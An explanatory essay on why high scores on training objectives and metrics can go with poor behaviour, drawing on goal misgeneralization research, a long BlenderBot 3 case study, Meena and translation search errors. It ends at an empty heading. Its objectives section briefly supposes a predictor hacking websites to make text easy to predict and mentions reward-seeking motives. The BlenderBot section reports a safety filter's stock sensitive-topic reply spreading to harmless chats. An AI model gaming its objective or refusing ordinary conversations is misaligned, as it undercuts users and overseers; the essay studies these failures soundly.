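# Judging a machine learning system by its objective function, and why high scores can go with stupid behaviour

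## Objective functions, metrics and the purpose of a system

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules for the task. A developer starts with a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure then changes the weights until the model does better on examples. The developer defines "better" exactly with an objective function, a formula that turns the model's outputs into a single number, which training pushes up or down. People call this number a loss if lower is better and a reward if higher is better. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* points out that a developer can maximise an objective by flipping its sign and minimising the result.

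After training, developers and their customers often judge a system by the objective function used to train it, or by a closely related metric. But a system can score well and still behave in ways that make little sense to the person using it.

### Training a next-word predictor

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which the model in their illustration gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The training text already contains the true next word, "all", so no person has to label anything. The loss for that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true word:

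loss = −ln p(true word)

The loss is zero when the model gives the correct word a probability of 1, and it rises more and more steeply as that probability nears zero. The logarithms that Thomas (2025) prints in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* give a loss of 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, 2.30 for 0.1 and 4.61 for 0.01. The model in the illustration has a loss of 0.82 for "all". How it divided the remaining probability among the wrong words doesn't affect the loss.

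In each training step, the model predicts the next word at every position in a batch of text, and the program averages the losses. The program then applies gradient descent, working out which direction of change in each weight would lower the average and moving the weight a small step that way. At every position the model receives the true preceding words, even if it guessed them wrong, a practice that Jurafsky and Martin call teacher forcing.

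Current chatbots have no single objective function, because they are trained in several stages and the target changes between stages. In a later draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe four. The model first learns to predict words in billions of words of web text, then in a collection of instructions and responses. Next, it is trained towards whichever of two responses a human or another model preferred. Finally, it is rewarded on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics problems.

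### Metric and purpose

A metric is a number that somebody computes after training to judge the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines it as a mathematical function that quantifies one evaluation criterion, and notes that it can reduce performance on a set of tasks to one score. A loss guides training, whereas a performance metric plays no part in training and is calculated on validation or test data, according to *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Developers keep test data separate from training data because a model can do well on its training examples and badly on new ones.

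An objective function and a metric can be almost the same formula. Perplexity, a standard metric for language models, is the exponential of the average loss on unseen text. Suppose a text has two words and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The average loss is 1.50 and the perplexity is 4.47, roughly the uncertainty of a random choice among four or five words.

Often, though, developers choose a metric to suit the task and then train on an approximation that takes less computation, as *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) describes. One reason is that gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the weights change, and *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) points out that many metrics do not. Accuracy, the share of right answers, stays flat under a small change in the weights and then jumps when an answer flips. The loss and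 the metric can even rank two models in opposite order. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.67. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.40 on the tenth. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, but its average loss is much better, at 0.10.

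A system's purpose is what the people who build or use it want from it, whether or not anyone has written that as a formula. Karen Sparck Jones and Julia Galliers wrote a questionnaire in 1995 for evaluating language-processing systems, and *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) adapts it to machine learning. The adapted version lists the model's purpose and the surroundings it works in separately from the evaluation criteria and the test data. The questionnaire also includes a question about whose interests prompted the evaluation, which is sensible because a funder and a user may want different things from the same product.

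When a system's purpose is hard to measure, people measure a proxy, which is something related to that purpose. Few people want a language model just to answer multiple-choice questions, but Jurafsky and Martin describe accuracy on MMLU, a set of 15,908 such questions in 57 subjects, as a useful proxy for a model's reasoning and factual knowledge.

Objectives can be proxies too. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix a person's ends with that person's beliefs about the means. Dialogue systems are a plausible example. According to *How to Evaluate Your Dialogue Models* (2021), a review of the field, developers who train these systems by reward mainly optimise the task success rate and the number of turns in the conversation. Someone booking a restaurant table presumably wants the table as an end, and a short conversation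 mostly as a means of saving time.

Once a metric exists, people easily forget that it differs from the criterion it stands for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion. It cites Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Whether a model aims at its objective

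Training selects among possible versions of a model by their scores, but the selected version does not necessarily aim at the score. Saying that a model "aims" at something need not imply that it has an inner life. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motivation as a description that helps predict a system's decisions, without claiming anything about its internal mechanism.

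In *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, Halberstadt (2021) considered what a vastly more capable version of GPT-3, an early large language model, might do if it aimed at accurate prediction. It might break into websites and make all their text identical, because identical text is easy to predict. He thought this unlikely because such hacking would improve the score only once the model did it very well, so training could not gradually lead the model towards it. He compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who want sex and use birth control.

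Turner (2022) argues more generally in *Reward is not the optimization target* that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent (a program that acts in an environment) gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object there, then training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

Experiments in simple settings support this. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun, a platform game. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough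 to produce an agent that could collect a coin placed anywhere. The task was still to collect the coin, so the difference came from the wider range of situations in training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most were then trained again with a goal that could differ from the first. Brown and Young next put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. The training objective did not determine this choice, but a model with one score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first round also persisted after the second, including preferences for features that the second goal lacked. These are toy mazes, but the results show that an objective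 can leave much of an agent's behaviour undetermined.

A trained system need not aim at the objective that selected it, but it may. Turner restricts his argument to one family of training methods and accepts that an agent can aim at reward. Mallen and Shlegeris include reward-seeking among the motivations that training can favour, along with others that would earn the same reward by a different route.

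### Components and whole systems

Many products contain several models. A component is a part with its own input, output and score, and in a pipeline the output of one component becomes the input of the next. Traditional dialogue systems for practical tasks are often built this way, and open-ended chatbots can be too. BlenderBot 3, for instance, has nine modules. As a simpler example, suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "Wake me at seven".

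| Component | What it does with the request | A usual metric |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Turns the sound into words | Word error rate: wrong, missing and extra words, as a share of the words spoken |
| Understanding | Labels the request "set alarm" and the time "seven" | Intent accuracy for the label; slot F1 for the details, which drops for both missed and invented ones |
| Choice of action | Sets the alarm, or asks whether the user means morning or evening | Task success rate |
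| Reply | Puts the result into a sentence | BLEU, the overlap in wording with a reference sentence; perplexity |

The 2020 review *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* lists these metrics for the three components after speech recognition. Component-level evaluation scores one component alone, usually on correct inputs that people have prepared. For example, a developer tests the understanding component on accurate transcripts rather than on the speech recogniser's output.

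System-level evaluation runs the assembled assistant on whole tasks or conversations, so each component works with the previous one's output and each turn builds on earlier ones. The evaluator can count completed tasks and the turns they took, or ask people how satisfied they were.

In a draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation. A speech recogniser may use a language model to score "back soonish" as likelier than "bassoon dish". To choose between two language models, a team can compare their perplexities, which is the intrinsic test, or run the whole recogniser with each model and see which transcript is more accurate, which is the extrinsic test. Jurafsky and Martin call the extrinsic test the only way to know whether a better component helps with the task. They recommend the intrinsic test as a quick substitute,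 because running large systems end to end is often very expensive.

### The argument for judging by scores

People judge systems by scores largely because automatic tests are easier to run than human evaluations. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) notes that human evaluation is intrusive, slow and hard to scale up. A stored test can run after every change to the software. It is also repeatable, so a team that runs the same test on Monday and on Friday can see whether the week's work made the model worse.

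Scores also let people who don't know each other compare their work, provided they test under the same conditions. Perplexities, for instance, compare well only between models that split text into words and word-parts in the same way. Five impressive conversations may be the best of fifty, but a score on a fixed test set includes the cases the system handled badly. Someone who dislikes the score has to find a fault in the test, which is more useful than arguing about taste. Anyone who distrusts scores needs to offer a better alternative than trying the system informally and reporting that it seemed fine.

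Getting from a number to a verdict on a system still takes some assumptions. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The objective measures what people want from the system.
2. If every component scores well, so does the whole.
3. A high average score means that the behaviour is sensible.
4. Test conditions stand for conditions of use.

Therefore, a high score shows a good system.

Premise 1 is that as the loss falls or the reward rises, the system comes closer to what its builders and users want. For the next-word predictor, this means that a lower loss per word goes with more useful text. People who judge the system by a separate metric must assume the same of that metric.

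A team that has tested its recogniser, its understanding component and the other parts separately needs Premise 2 to expect a good assistant from the combined results. An evaluator who scores only the assembled system does not need the premise.

A score is nearly always an average over many examples, while a user has one conversation at a time. Premise 3 is that a system with a high average score will behave sensibly in the particular case, meaning that its behaviour will fit the context, agree with what the system said or did before, and serve its purpose.

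Premise 4 is that the test matches the intended use closely enough, both in its examples and in how the system receives them, for the score to hold after release. Jurafsky and Martin advise developers to choose a test set that matches the intended use, such as text from chemistry lectures for a system that will transcribe chemistry lectures, or hotel booking requests for one that will translate them.

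## BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built from nine modules

On August 5, 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT appeared, Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States. It could search the internet, keep notes from earlier conversations and chat about almost any subject. Meta published its design, training data and test results, and later released hundreds of thousands of its conversations with the public, which together provide an unusually full record for checking the four premises. Current chatbots are far more capable, and developers train them differently.

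### The modules in order

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that divides the work of replying among nine modules. Eight of them are the same language model doing different jobs. In the full-size bot, this was OPT-175B, a Meta model with 175 billion weights. A control code in the input selects the job, and the model writes the result as text. The ninth module, internet search, is a call to a search engine.

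| Step | Module | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search decision | "Search" or "do not search" |
| 2 | Memory decision | Whether to consult the stored notes |
| 3 | Search query | A short query for the search engine |
| 4 | Internet search | Documents from the web |
| 5 | Knowledge | A short passage based on those documents |
| 6 | Memory recall | A stored note that seems to bear on the conversation |
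| 7 | Entity | A name or topic from the conversation so far |
| 8 | Reply | The message for the user |
| 9 | Memory writing | A one-line note on what someone just said, or nothing |

Steps 3 to 5 run only after a decision to search, and step 6 only after a decision to consult the notes. Step 7 is a fallback for messages that seem to need neither. The system adds the results to the text of the conversation, and the reply module uses the combined text to write its message. Some notes are about the user and others are about the bot, which has an invented persona of a few lines, with details such as a job or a favourite subject.

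### What the modules learned to imitate

Each module learned much like the next-word predictor described earlier, by predicting a target text for each input. What a module learned therefore depended on where its targets came from.

Some of the correct outputs came from people. For example, the model could learn to write search queries by imitating those that crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) had typed while chatting. But most collections of ordinary chat don't record whether a web search would have helped at any point, so Shuster and colleagues used rules to supply the missing outputs. On ordinary chat data, the correct search decision was "search" if the context contained an entity, such as the name of a person or place. The correct memory to recall was the persona line that shared the most words with the next utterance.

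Both rules are simple proxies for whether a search or a memory would improve the reply, and both are often right. Someone who mentions Lisbon may well welcome a fact about Lisbon, and someone who is about to mention a dog probably has the line about the dog in mind. But neither rule measures the improvement itself, so a module could follow the first rule perfectly and still look up the name of the user's aunt, which probably wouldn't help.

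The second rule picks the persona line that the next utterance most resembles, so in the training data the recalled line and the reply tend to be about the same thing. If the reply module learned from the same pairs, it could have learned to talk about whatever line it received, even if that line was irrelevant. That is an inference from the labelling rule, but it would help explain why the bot tended to steer conversations back to its persona, which users soon noticed.

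### One message through the pipeline

This example is invented, and the real bot might have handled the message well. Suppose a user writes that her sister Florence is getting married on Saturday and she has no idea what to wear. One line of the bot's persona is "I sell ice cream every Saturday".

The message contains a name, so by the training rule the correct decision is "search". The query module produces "what to wear Florence Saturday", which is short, keeps the main words of the message and looks like something a person would type. The search engine returns pages that match the query, most of them advice for tourists in Italy. From these the knowledge module takes the accurate statement that visitors to the cathedral in Florence must cover their shoulders and knees. The memory module retrieves the line about ice cream, which shares the word "Saturday" with the reply that follows. The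 reply module then writes a fluent message that uses both. The chatbot advises the user to cover her shoulders and knees in Florence, and offers to meet her there afterwards, since it sells ice cream every Saturday.

Anyone reading the whole exchange can see that Florence is the bride. An evaluator who checked each module by its own standard would find little to object to, except perhaps that the query left out the word "sister". Even the note the bot stores in the last step, that the user's sister is getting married, is correct.

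### The safety filter

Meta also placed a safety classifier, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, between the reply module and the user. If the classifier labelled a reply unsafe, the system instead sent a stock message that changed the subject.

A sudden change of subject can look stupid even when the filter is working as designed. In Hammond's *Spoofing the Blenderbot*, the reporter asks the bot what it fears, and the bot apologizes for the question and suggests talking about exploitation films. This looks like the filter at work, although the exchange alone can't confirm it. The filter was meant to keep offensive text from the user, and by that measure a baffling reply about films counts as a success. Meta AI conceded in its announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that avoiding sensitive topics could produce replies that seem off topic, and argued that safety was worth some loss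 of engagement in the short term.

In a follow-up experiment, a large gain on one of the two goals came with a large loss on the other. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, tried to train a smaller, safer version of the bot, with 3 billion weights. They took conversations in which the bot had said something unsafe and trained the model to give a fixed reply instead, which called the subject sensitive and proposed another. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies rose from 59.8% to 99.4%. But the share of replies that an automatic judge rated good fell from 90.4% to 39.7%, because the model had begun to give the fixed reply in harmless conversations too.

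Xu and colleagues then avoided the loss by varying the wording of the safe reply and adding training examples that penalised it in harmless contexts. The share of good replies returned to 90.4%, and safety in the hostile conversations stayed at 99.6%. The first version had failed because its training target left out when not to change the subject.

The classifier's score on a standard test was also a poor guide to its performance in public. Xu and colleagues report that its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 93.6 on a standard set of unsafe messages and 51.4 on messages from the public website. The second score makes the classifier look worse than it was, because it had been running on the website, so any unsafe message from the bot in that data was one it had already missed. Retraining the classifier on the public conversations raised its score on that data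 to 98.4.

The filter also didn't check whether statements were true, so a false statement in polite language could pass. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), a critique of the previous version, BlenderBot 2, points out that the bot's safety classifier looked for bias and sensitive topics and that nothing verified the information from the web.

### Meta's tests

Shuster and colleagues report perplexity on the target text for most modules, but not for the two decision modules, and they report no accuracy for most of the nine. Their figures therefore don't show how often the bot searched when it should have, or how often it recalled a useful note. Any claim that every part of BlenderBot 3 succeeded is partly an inference, so the bot is weaker evidence than it may first appear against Premise 2, that good components make a good whole.

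In Meta's main test of the assembled bot, crowdworkers each played an assigned role in a short conversation with one model, judged its replies as they went and gave it an overall score at the end. Shuster and colleagues collected 100 dialogues per model. BlenderBot 3 scored 4.45 out of 5, and the crowdworkers marked only 2.1% of its turns as factually incorrect.

The low error rate is easy to misread because it is a share of all turns, and many turns in a friendly chat state no fact that anyone could check. The role-play also matters, because a person who is pretending to be somebody else will probably not object when the bot mentions its father or its job, whereas a member of the public who knows it is a program may call this lying. The bot did less well on consistency. The crowdworkers judged 85.8% of its replies consistent, so about one in seven was not.

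A second test was closer to ordinary use, because the crowdworkers brought open-ended tasks to the conversation. They rated 64.8% of replies good. When a reply was bad, they could say what had gone wrong, and they blamed the search query in 7.5% of replies, the search results in 11.6% and the final response in 8.2%. About 70% of the faults traced to these three stages therefore arose before the bot started to write its answer. A user would naturally blame the answer, because it is the only part they see.

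Shuster and colleagues also compared the bot with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, on topical questions. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date by 82% to 18% and more specific by 76% to 24%, but they found InstructGPT more sensible by 57% to 43%. The first result is unsurprising, since only BlenderBot 3 could search the web. Meta AI's announcement included the first two results but not the third.

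Before the launch, Meta used advertisements to bring some members of the public to the bot. Each message had buttons for approval and disapproval, and users who disapproved could give a reason. Of 9,197 messages, users flagged 0.16% (about fifteen) as rude or inappropriate and 1.15% as off topic.

### What users met

Kelsey Piper, a journalist, tested BlenderBot 3 for Vox in the month of its launch. She put the same questions to GPT-3, a two-year-old OpenAI model that was not designed as a chatbot, and used the first answer from each. BlenderBot 3 did much worse. She first asked whether to replace an injured hand with one from the grocery store and whether to put a dog in the refrigerator on a hot day. The bot's answers were so poor that she suspected the safety filter was interfering and moved to harmless subjects, but those answers were poor too. When she asked for a story for her five-year-old,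 the bot recommended *Room*, a film about a woman whose abductor holds her captive and rapes her.

Piper found that the bot constantly invented facts about itself and then contradicted them, sometimes in the next sentence. It also kept returning to Genghis Khan, who was part of the persona it had drawn for her. It said he was the person it admired most, its ideal holiday was a trip to see his statues in Mongolia, and its favourite film was a documentary about him. It also claimed he had founded several research universities that don't exist. Each of these replies is grammatical, and some answer the question, so the problems are easier to see over a whole conversation than in a single message.

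Other journalists had similar experiences. Hearing (2022), in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, reported that the bot seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. It told a Wall Street Journal writer that Donald Trump was still in office, according to PC Gamer's *Meta chatbot claims Mark Zuckerberg is 'cooler than Dragon Age'*. The bot made this mistake even though it could look up the news. Meyer (2022) collected its descriptions of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative" depending on who asked.

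Journalists choose striking examples, and a bot that produced millions of messages was bound to supply some. Meta's defenders could also point out that the company had promised very little. Uproxx's *Did Meta learn nothing from the failed Tay experiment?* quotes the notice warning visitors that the bot might make "untrue or contradictory statements". Meta wanted to collect failures and learn from them, so a bot that failed in public was still useful to the company, although visitors presumably wanted a decent conversation.

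Xu and colleagues provide a better measure of how often the bot failed. They analysed 2.76 million messages that it sent between August and November 2022, and had three crowdworkers vote on each message in a sample. Their results differ greatly from the button feedback.

| Who judged the bot's messages | Result |
|---|---|
| Users before the launch (Shuster and colleagues) | 0.16% rude or inappropriate, 1.15% off topic |
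| Users in the first days (Meta AI) | 0.11% inappropriate, 1.36% nonsensical, 1% off topic |
| Users, August to November (Xu and colleagues) | About 2.2% disliked for any reason |
| Crowdworkers, August to November (Xu and colleagues) | 16.9% bad, including 6.4% that ignored the user's last message and 6.0% nonsensical |

The bot sent about twelve messages in an average conversation, so a rate of 16.9% means roughly two bad messages per conversation. Hostile users explain only part of this. Xu and colleagues classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial, using a rough threshold based on how many messages the safety classifier had flagged. In those conversations 22.8% of the bot's messages were bad, compared with 14.5% in the rest.

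The users' buttons gave such low figures mainly because people rarely pressed them. The crowdworkers judged 17.5% of the messages that drew no reaction to be bad. Combining their verdicts on each kind of message suggests that users gave a negative rating to only about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would have called bad. For *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots* (2023), Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues watched 40 people chat freely with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes and then interviewed them. Rating a message interrupted the conversation, and one participant said they would not stop to evaluate a chat while absorbed in it. A low rate of complaints may therefore partly reflect how absorbed the users were.

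The same participants gave the bot a median of 5 out of 5 for friendliness but only 3 for coherence. The coherence ratings may have depended partly on the bot's appearance. Half of the participants saw a simple cartoon face beside the chat, and they rated the bot's coherence at 3.6 on average, against 3.0 for the others, who talked to the same language model. With 20 people in each group, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

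Crowdworkers aren't a perfect standard either. They rated as good 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical. Those users may have been careless or mischievous, or they may have known what they meant by their questions and recognised useless answers that looked reasonable to a stranger. The true rate of bad messages could be higher or lower than 16.9%, but it is very unlikely to be near 2%.

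### Three explanations

One explanation is that the underlying language model was weak. Piper leaned towards this explanation and suggested that Meta's AI researchers had fallen behind their rivals, though she couldn't get access to OPT-175B to test it on its own. The comparison with InstructGPT also supports it, but InstructGPT differed from BlenderBot 3 in its training as well as its base model.

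Xu and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the base model and changing the later training. They trained OPT-175B again, adding data from the public conversations, to make BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers then judged replies from both bots in 213 conversations on safe subjects. The share of good replies rose from 85.3% to 94.4%, so the base model was capable of much better behaviour than the public had seen. Xu and colleagues also changed the base and kept the later training, using BlenderBot 3's original tasks to train two versions of Llama, a newer Meta model with strong reported results. Only 72.3% and 75.8% of their replies were good. Switching to a more admired base therefore didn't fix the problem, though the base may still matter, because the Llama models were smaller and had seen less dialogue in their initial training.

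These results support the second explanation, that the bot's training data were too narrow. Crowdworkers had produced much of the data by chatting on request, and the public wanted to talk about other things, including Meta itself. But adding more data did not always help. In trials with the smaller version, an automatic judge rated 83.3% of the original bot's replies good. The figure was 82.9% after adding other public dialogue collections, 79.0% after adding everything that users had written on the website, and only 84.2% after adding all the bot's own past messages. It rose to 90.3% when Xu and colleagues added only the past messages that the judge had labelled good. Using the same judge for scoring inflates this result, but the human ratings of the full-size bot moved in the same direction.

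So the training target made a difference, as well as the subject matter. The original bot learned to imitate whatever came next in a conversation, while its successor learned to imitate replies that a person, or a model of a person, had approved. In the terms of Premise 1, the first objective was a poorer measure of what people wanted.

The third explanation is that the combination of modules is at fault, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the role-play test, crowdworkers judged 87.0% of replies from the first BlenderBot consistent, slightly more than BlenderBot 3's 85.8%. The first BlenderBot was a far smaller model with no modules. With 100 short dialogues per model, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Still, the added size, search and memory had not made BlenderBot 3 measurably more consistent. The faults that crowdworkers traced to queries and search results also count as evidence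 for this explanation, because a bot that never searches cannot make them.

However, dividing the work into modules does not seem to be enough to ruin a chatbot. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022) describes SeeKeR, an earlier Meta chatbot with separate steps for search, knowledge and reply, which human judges rated more consistent than the first two BlenderBots. A variant that used separate models for the query and knowledge steps, instead of one shared model, did worse, but the separate models were small, so the result may reflect their size. BlenderBot 3x also kept the original module training tasks and still reached 94.4%.

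Changing the training data and targets removed more than half of the bad replies, so they probably account for the largest share. The modules better explain the form that some of the failures took. A weak model or a narrow training set can make a chatbot dull, ignorant or wrong, but a chatbot is much more likely to mention Genghis Khan in every answer if one module keeps passing his name to the next.

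## Does a better score on the objective mean better behaviour?

BlenderBot 3 improved when Meta changed what it learned to imitate, so some objectives are closer than others to what people want. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that a system's behaviour improves as its score on its own objective improves. For language models, the objective is usually next-word prediction, and the score is usually perplexity, where lower is better.

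### Perplexity and human ratings of Meena

The best evidence that a better score means better behaviour comes from Meena, a Google chatbot from January 2020. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena as a single network with 2.6 billion weights, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It learned only to predict the next piece of a reply from up to seven earlier messages, and had no modules for searching or remembering.

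Crowdworkers then judged whether each reply made sense in context. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, off the subject or factually wrong. If it made sense, they also judged whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", then "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a remark about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. The sensibleness and specificity average is the mean of the two percentages, so a chatbot with 80% sensible replies and 60% specific ones scores 70%.

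Adiwardana and colleagues had crowdworkers judge whether chatbot replies were specific as well as sensible, because vague replies can easily be sensible. They wrote a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. None of the program's replies were specific, so its combined rating was 35%, below DialoGPT's 51%.

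Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena, varying the size, design and length of training, and compared each version's perplexity with its human rating. When crowdworkers chatted freely with the bots, R² was 0.93, meaning a straight line relating perplexity to the rating accounted for 93% of the variation in ratings between versions. On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, R² was 0.94. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had a human rating of 72%, while people chatting with each other scored 86%. The researchers were surprised because earlier automatic metrics such as BLEU had correlated poorly with human judgment.

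This result is hard to dismiss, because no one had given the model a definition of "sensible" and the ratings did not depend on the perplexities. A plausible explanation is that a model can't predict human replies well without keeping track of the subject of the conversation.

But the versions were similar, with the same training data and the same procedure for picking replies. The researchers then raised the best version's rating from 72% to 79% without retraining the model, so its perplexity stayed the same. Two points came from a different way of choosing words. The rest came from a rule that deleted replies repeating an earlier message. Such repetition had occurred in about a third of conversations. In one, Meena says it would love to go to Japan, and says so again when the user asks whether it is lying. Together, the two changes closed half of the gap between Meena's rating and a human's,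 but perplexity does not measure their effect.

### Loss and ability in later models

Later research looks more broadly at whether a lower loss in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, goes with better results on tasks such as answering questions. Several studies suggest that it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the loss predicted task performance regardless of the size of the model or its training data, although on some tasks models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, fell on a single curve relating loss to average task results.

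Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that the training data mostly determines that curve, while model size and even large differences in design have limited effect. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, turn this into the working assumption that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities.

That assumption doesn't imply that a lower loss brings better performance, which Premise 1 requires. Two models with equal loss might be equally good at arithmetic, and a third with a lower loss might still be worse than both. In practice, performance often doesn't improve regularly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance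 was noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or at some point got worse.

They also found that the text used to measure loss can change which models look better. At a given loss on web text, models trained on one collection of web data answered questions in conversation better than models trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on program code instead, the order reversed. A developer who reports a single perplexity for a model has chosen which text to measure it on, and that choice may favour one training collection over another.

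Exceptions also occur among models that differ only in design or length of training. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a wide, shallow language model had a clearly lower training loss than a deep, narrow one but did slightly worse on tasks. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of electrical brain recordings. Further training lowered one model's loss from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average result on tasks fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. These drops are too small to count as stupid behaviour, but choosing by loss alone would have meant keeping the model that did worse on tasks.

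Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, and a better pretrained model does not always make a better chatbot. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining, and gave each the same training in following instructions. Before that training, the copies with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the copy that had seen 3 trillion words and word-parts did 2% to 3% worse on several tests than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. They suggest that long pretraining makes a model more fragile. When they added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the performance of those with longer pretraining fell more. They saw no decline in models with 7 billion weights over the same range of pretraining,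 so this may be a minor problem for the large models that most people use.

The link between perplexity and accuracy can also depend on how similar the test data are to the training data. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), Veličković, Barbero and colleagues trained a small model to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths used in training, perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, which is close to perfect because lower perplexity is better. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The model had become more confident as training went on, and a mistake made with high confidence raises perplexity far more than one made with low confidence.

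Perplexity can predict some abilities but not others in the same set of models. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared models that engineers had compressed to save memory. Perplexity on encyclopedia articles ranked the compression methods correctly for classifying financial texts but incorrectly for answering questions with numbers. Someone who wants a model for reading balance sheets would therefore learn little from this measure.

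The evidence supports a limited version of Premise 1. Among models trained on the same data by similar methods, much lower loss usually comes with better performance. Small differences in loss, and comparisons across different data, are much less informative.

### The most probable translation

The studies so far compare models by how well they predict text that people wrote. A harsher test is to examine the output to which a model assigns the highest probability. If training for low loss teaches a model what good text is, that output should be very good.

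Until 2019 this was difficult to test in machine translation. A translation model builds a sentence word by word. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next word and to a marker that ends the sentence. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words and the end marker. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word-parts, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can try them all. Most systems instead used beam search, which keeps a few of the most probable unfinished translations at each step and drops the rest. When a translation was bad, it was reasonable to suspect that beam search had dropped a better one.

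Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that is certain to find the most probable translation. They started with the probability of the translation that beam search had found, then explored the alternatives one branch at a time. Each added word can only lower a translation's probability, so they could abandon a branch as soon as its unfinished translation became less probable than the best complete one. They ran this search on 2,169 English news sentences with a standard model trained to translate into German.

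For 51.8% of the sentences, the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than any German sentence. BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a human translation, was 30.3 with a beam of ten and 2.1 with the exact search. The system was usable only because beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. A larger, carefully tuned model did better but still ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences.

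The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that a model translates a 20-word sentence well and gives each correct word, and the end marker after them, a probability of 0.8. The rest goes to synonyms and other word orders. The probability of the full translation is then

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (21 times) = 0.0092

If the model also gives a probability of 0.01 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty translation scores higher, because its probability is just that one factor. For a 40-word translation the product is about 0.0001, so an even smaller chance of stopping at once is enough. This fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the empty translation nearly always scored highest for sentences of more than about 40 words and word-parts.

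Training does very little to remove that 0.01. If the model moved that probability to the correct first word, the loss at that position would fall from 0.223 to 0.211, an improvement of 0.0006 when averaged over the 21 positions. That change is too small to notice in the loss, but it determines whether the top-rated output is a good translation or an empty one.

Engineers had already seen milder signs of this. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, shows that BLEU rises until the beam holds ten candidates and then falls, because a more thorough search finds translations that are too short.

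### Repetitive text

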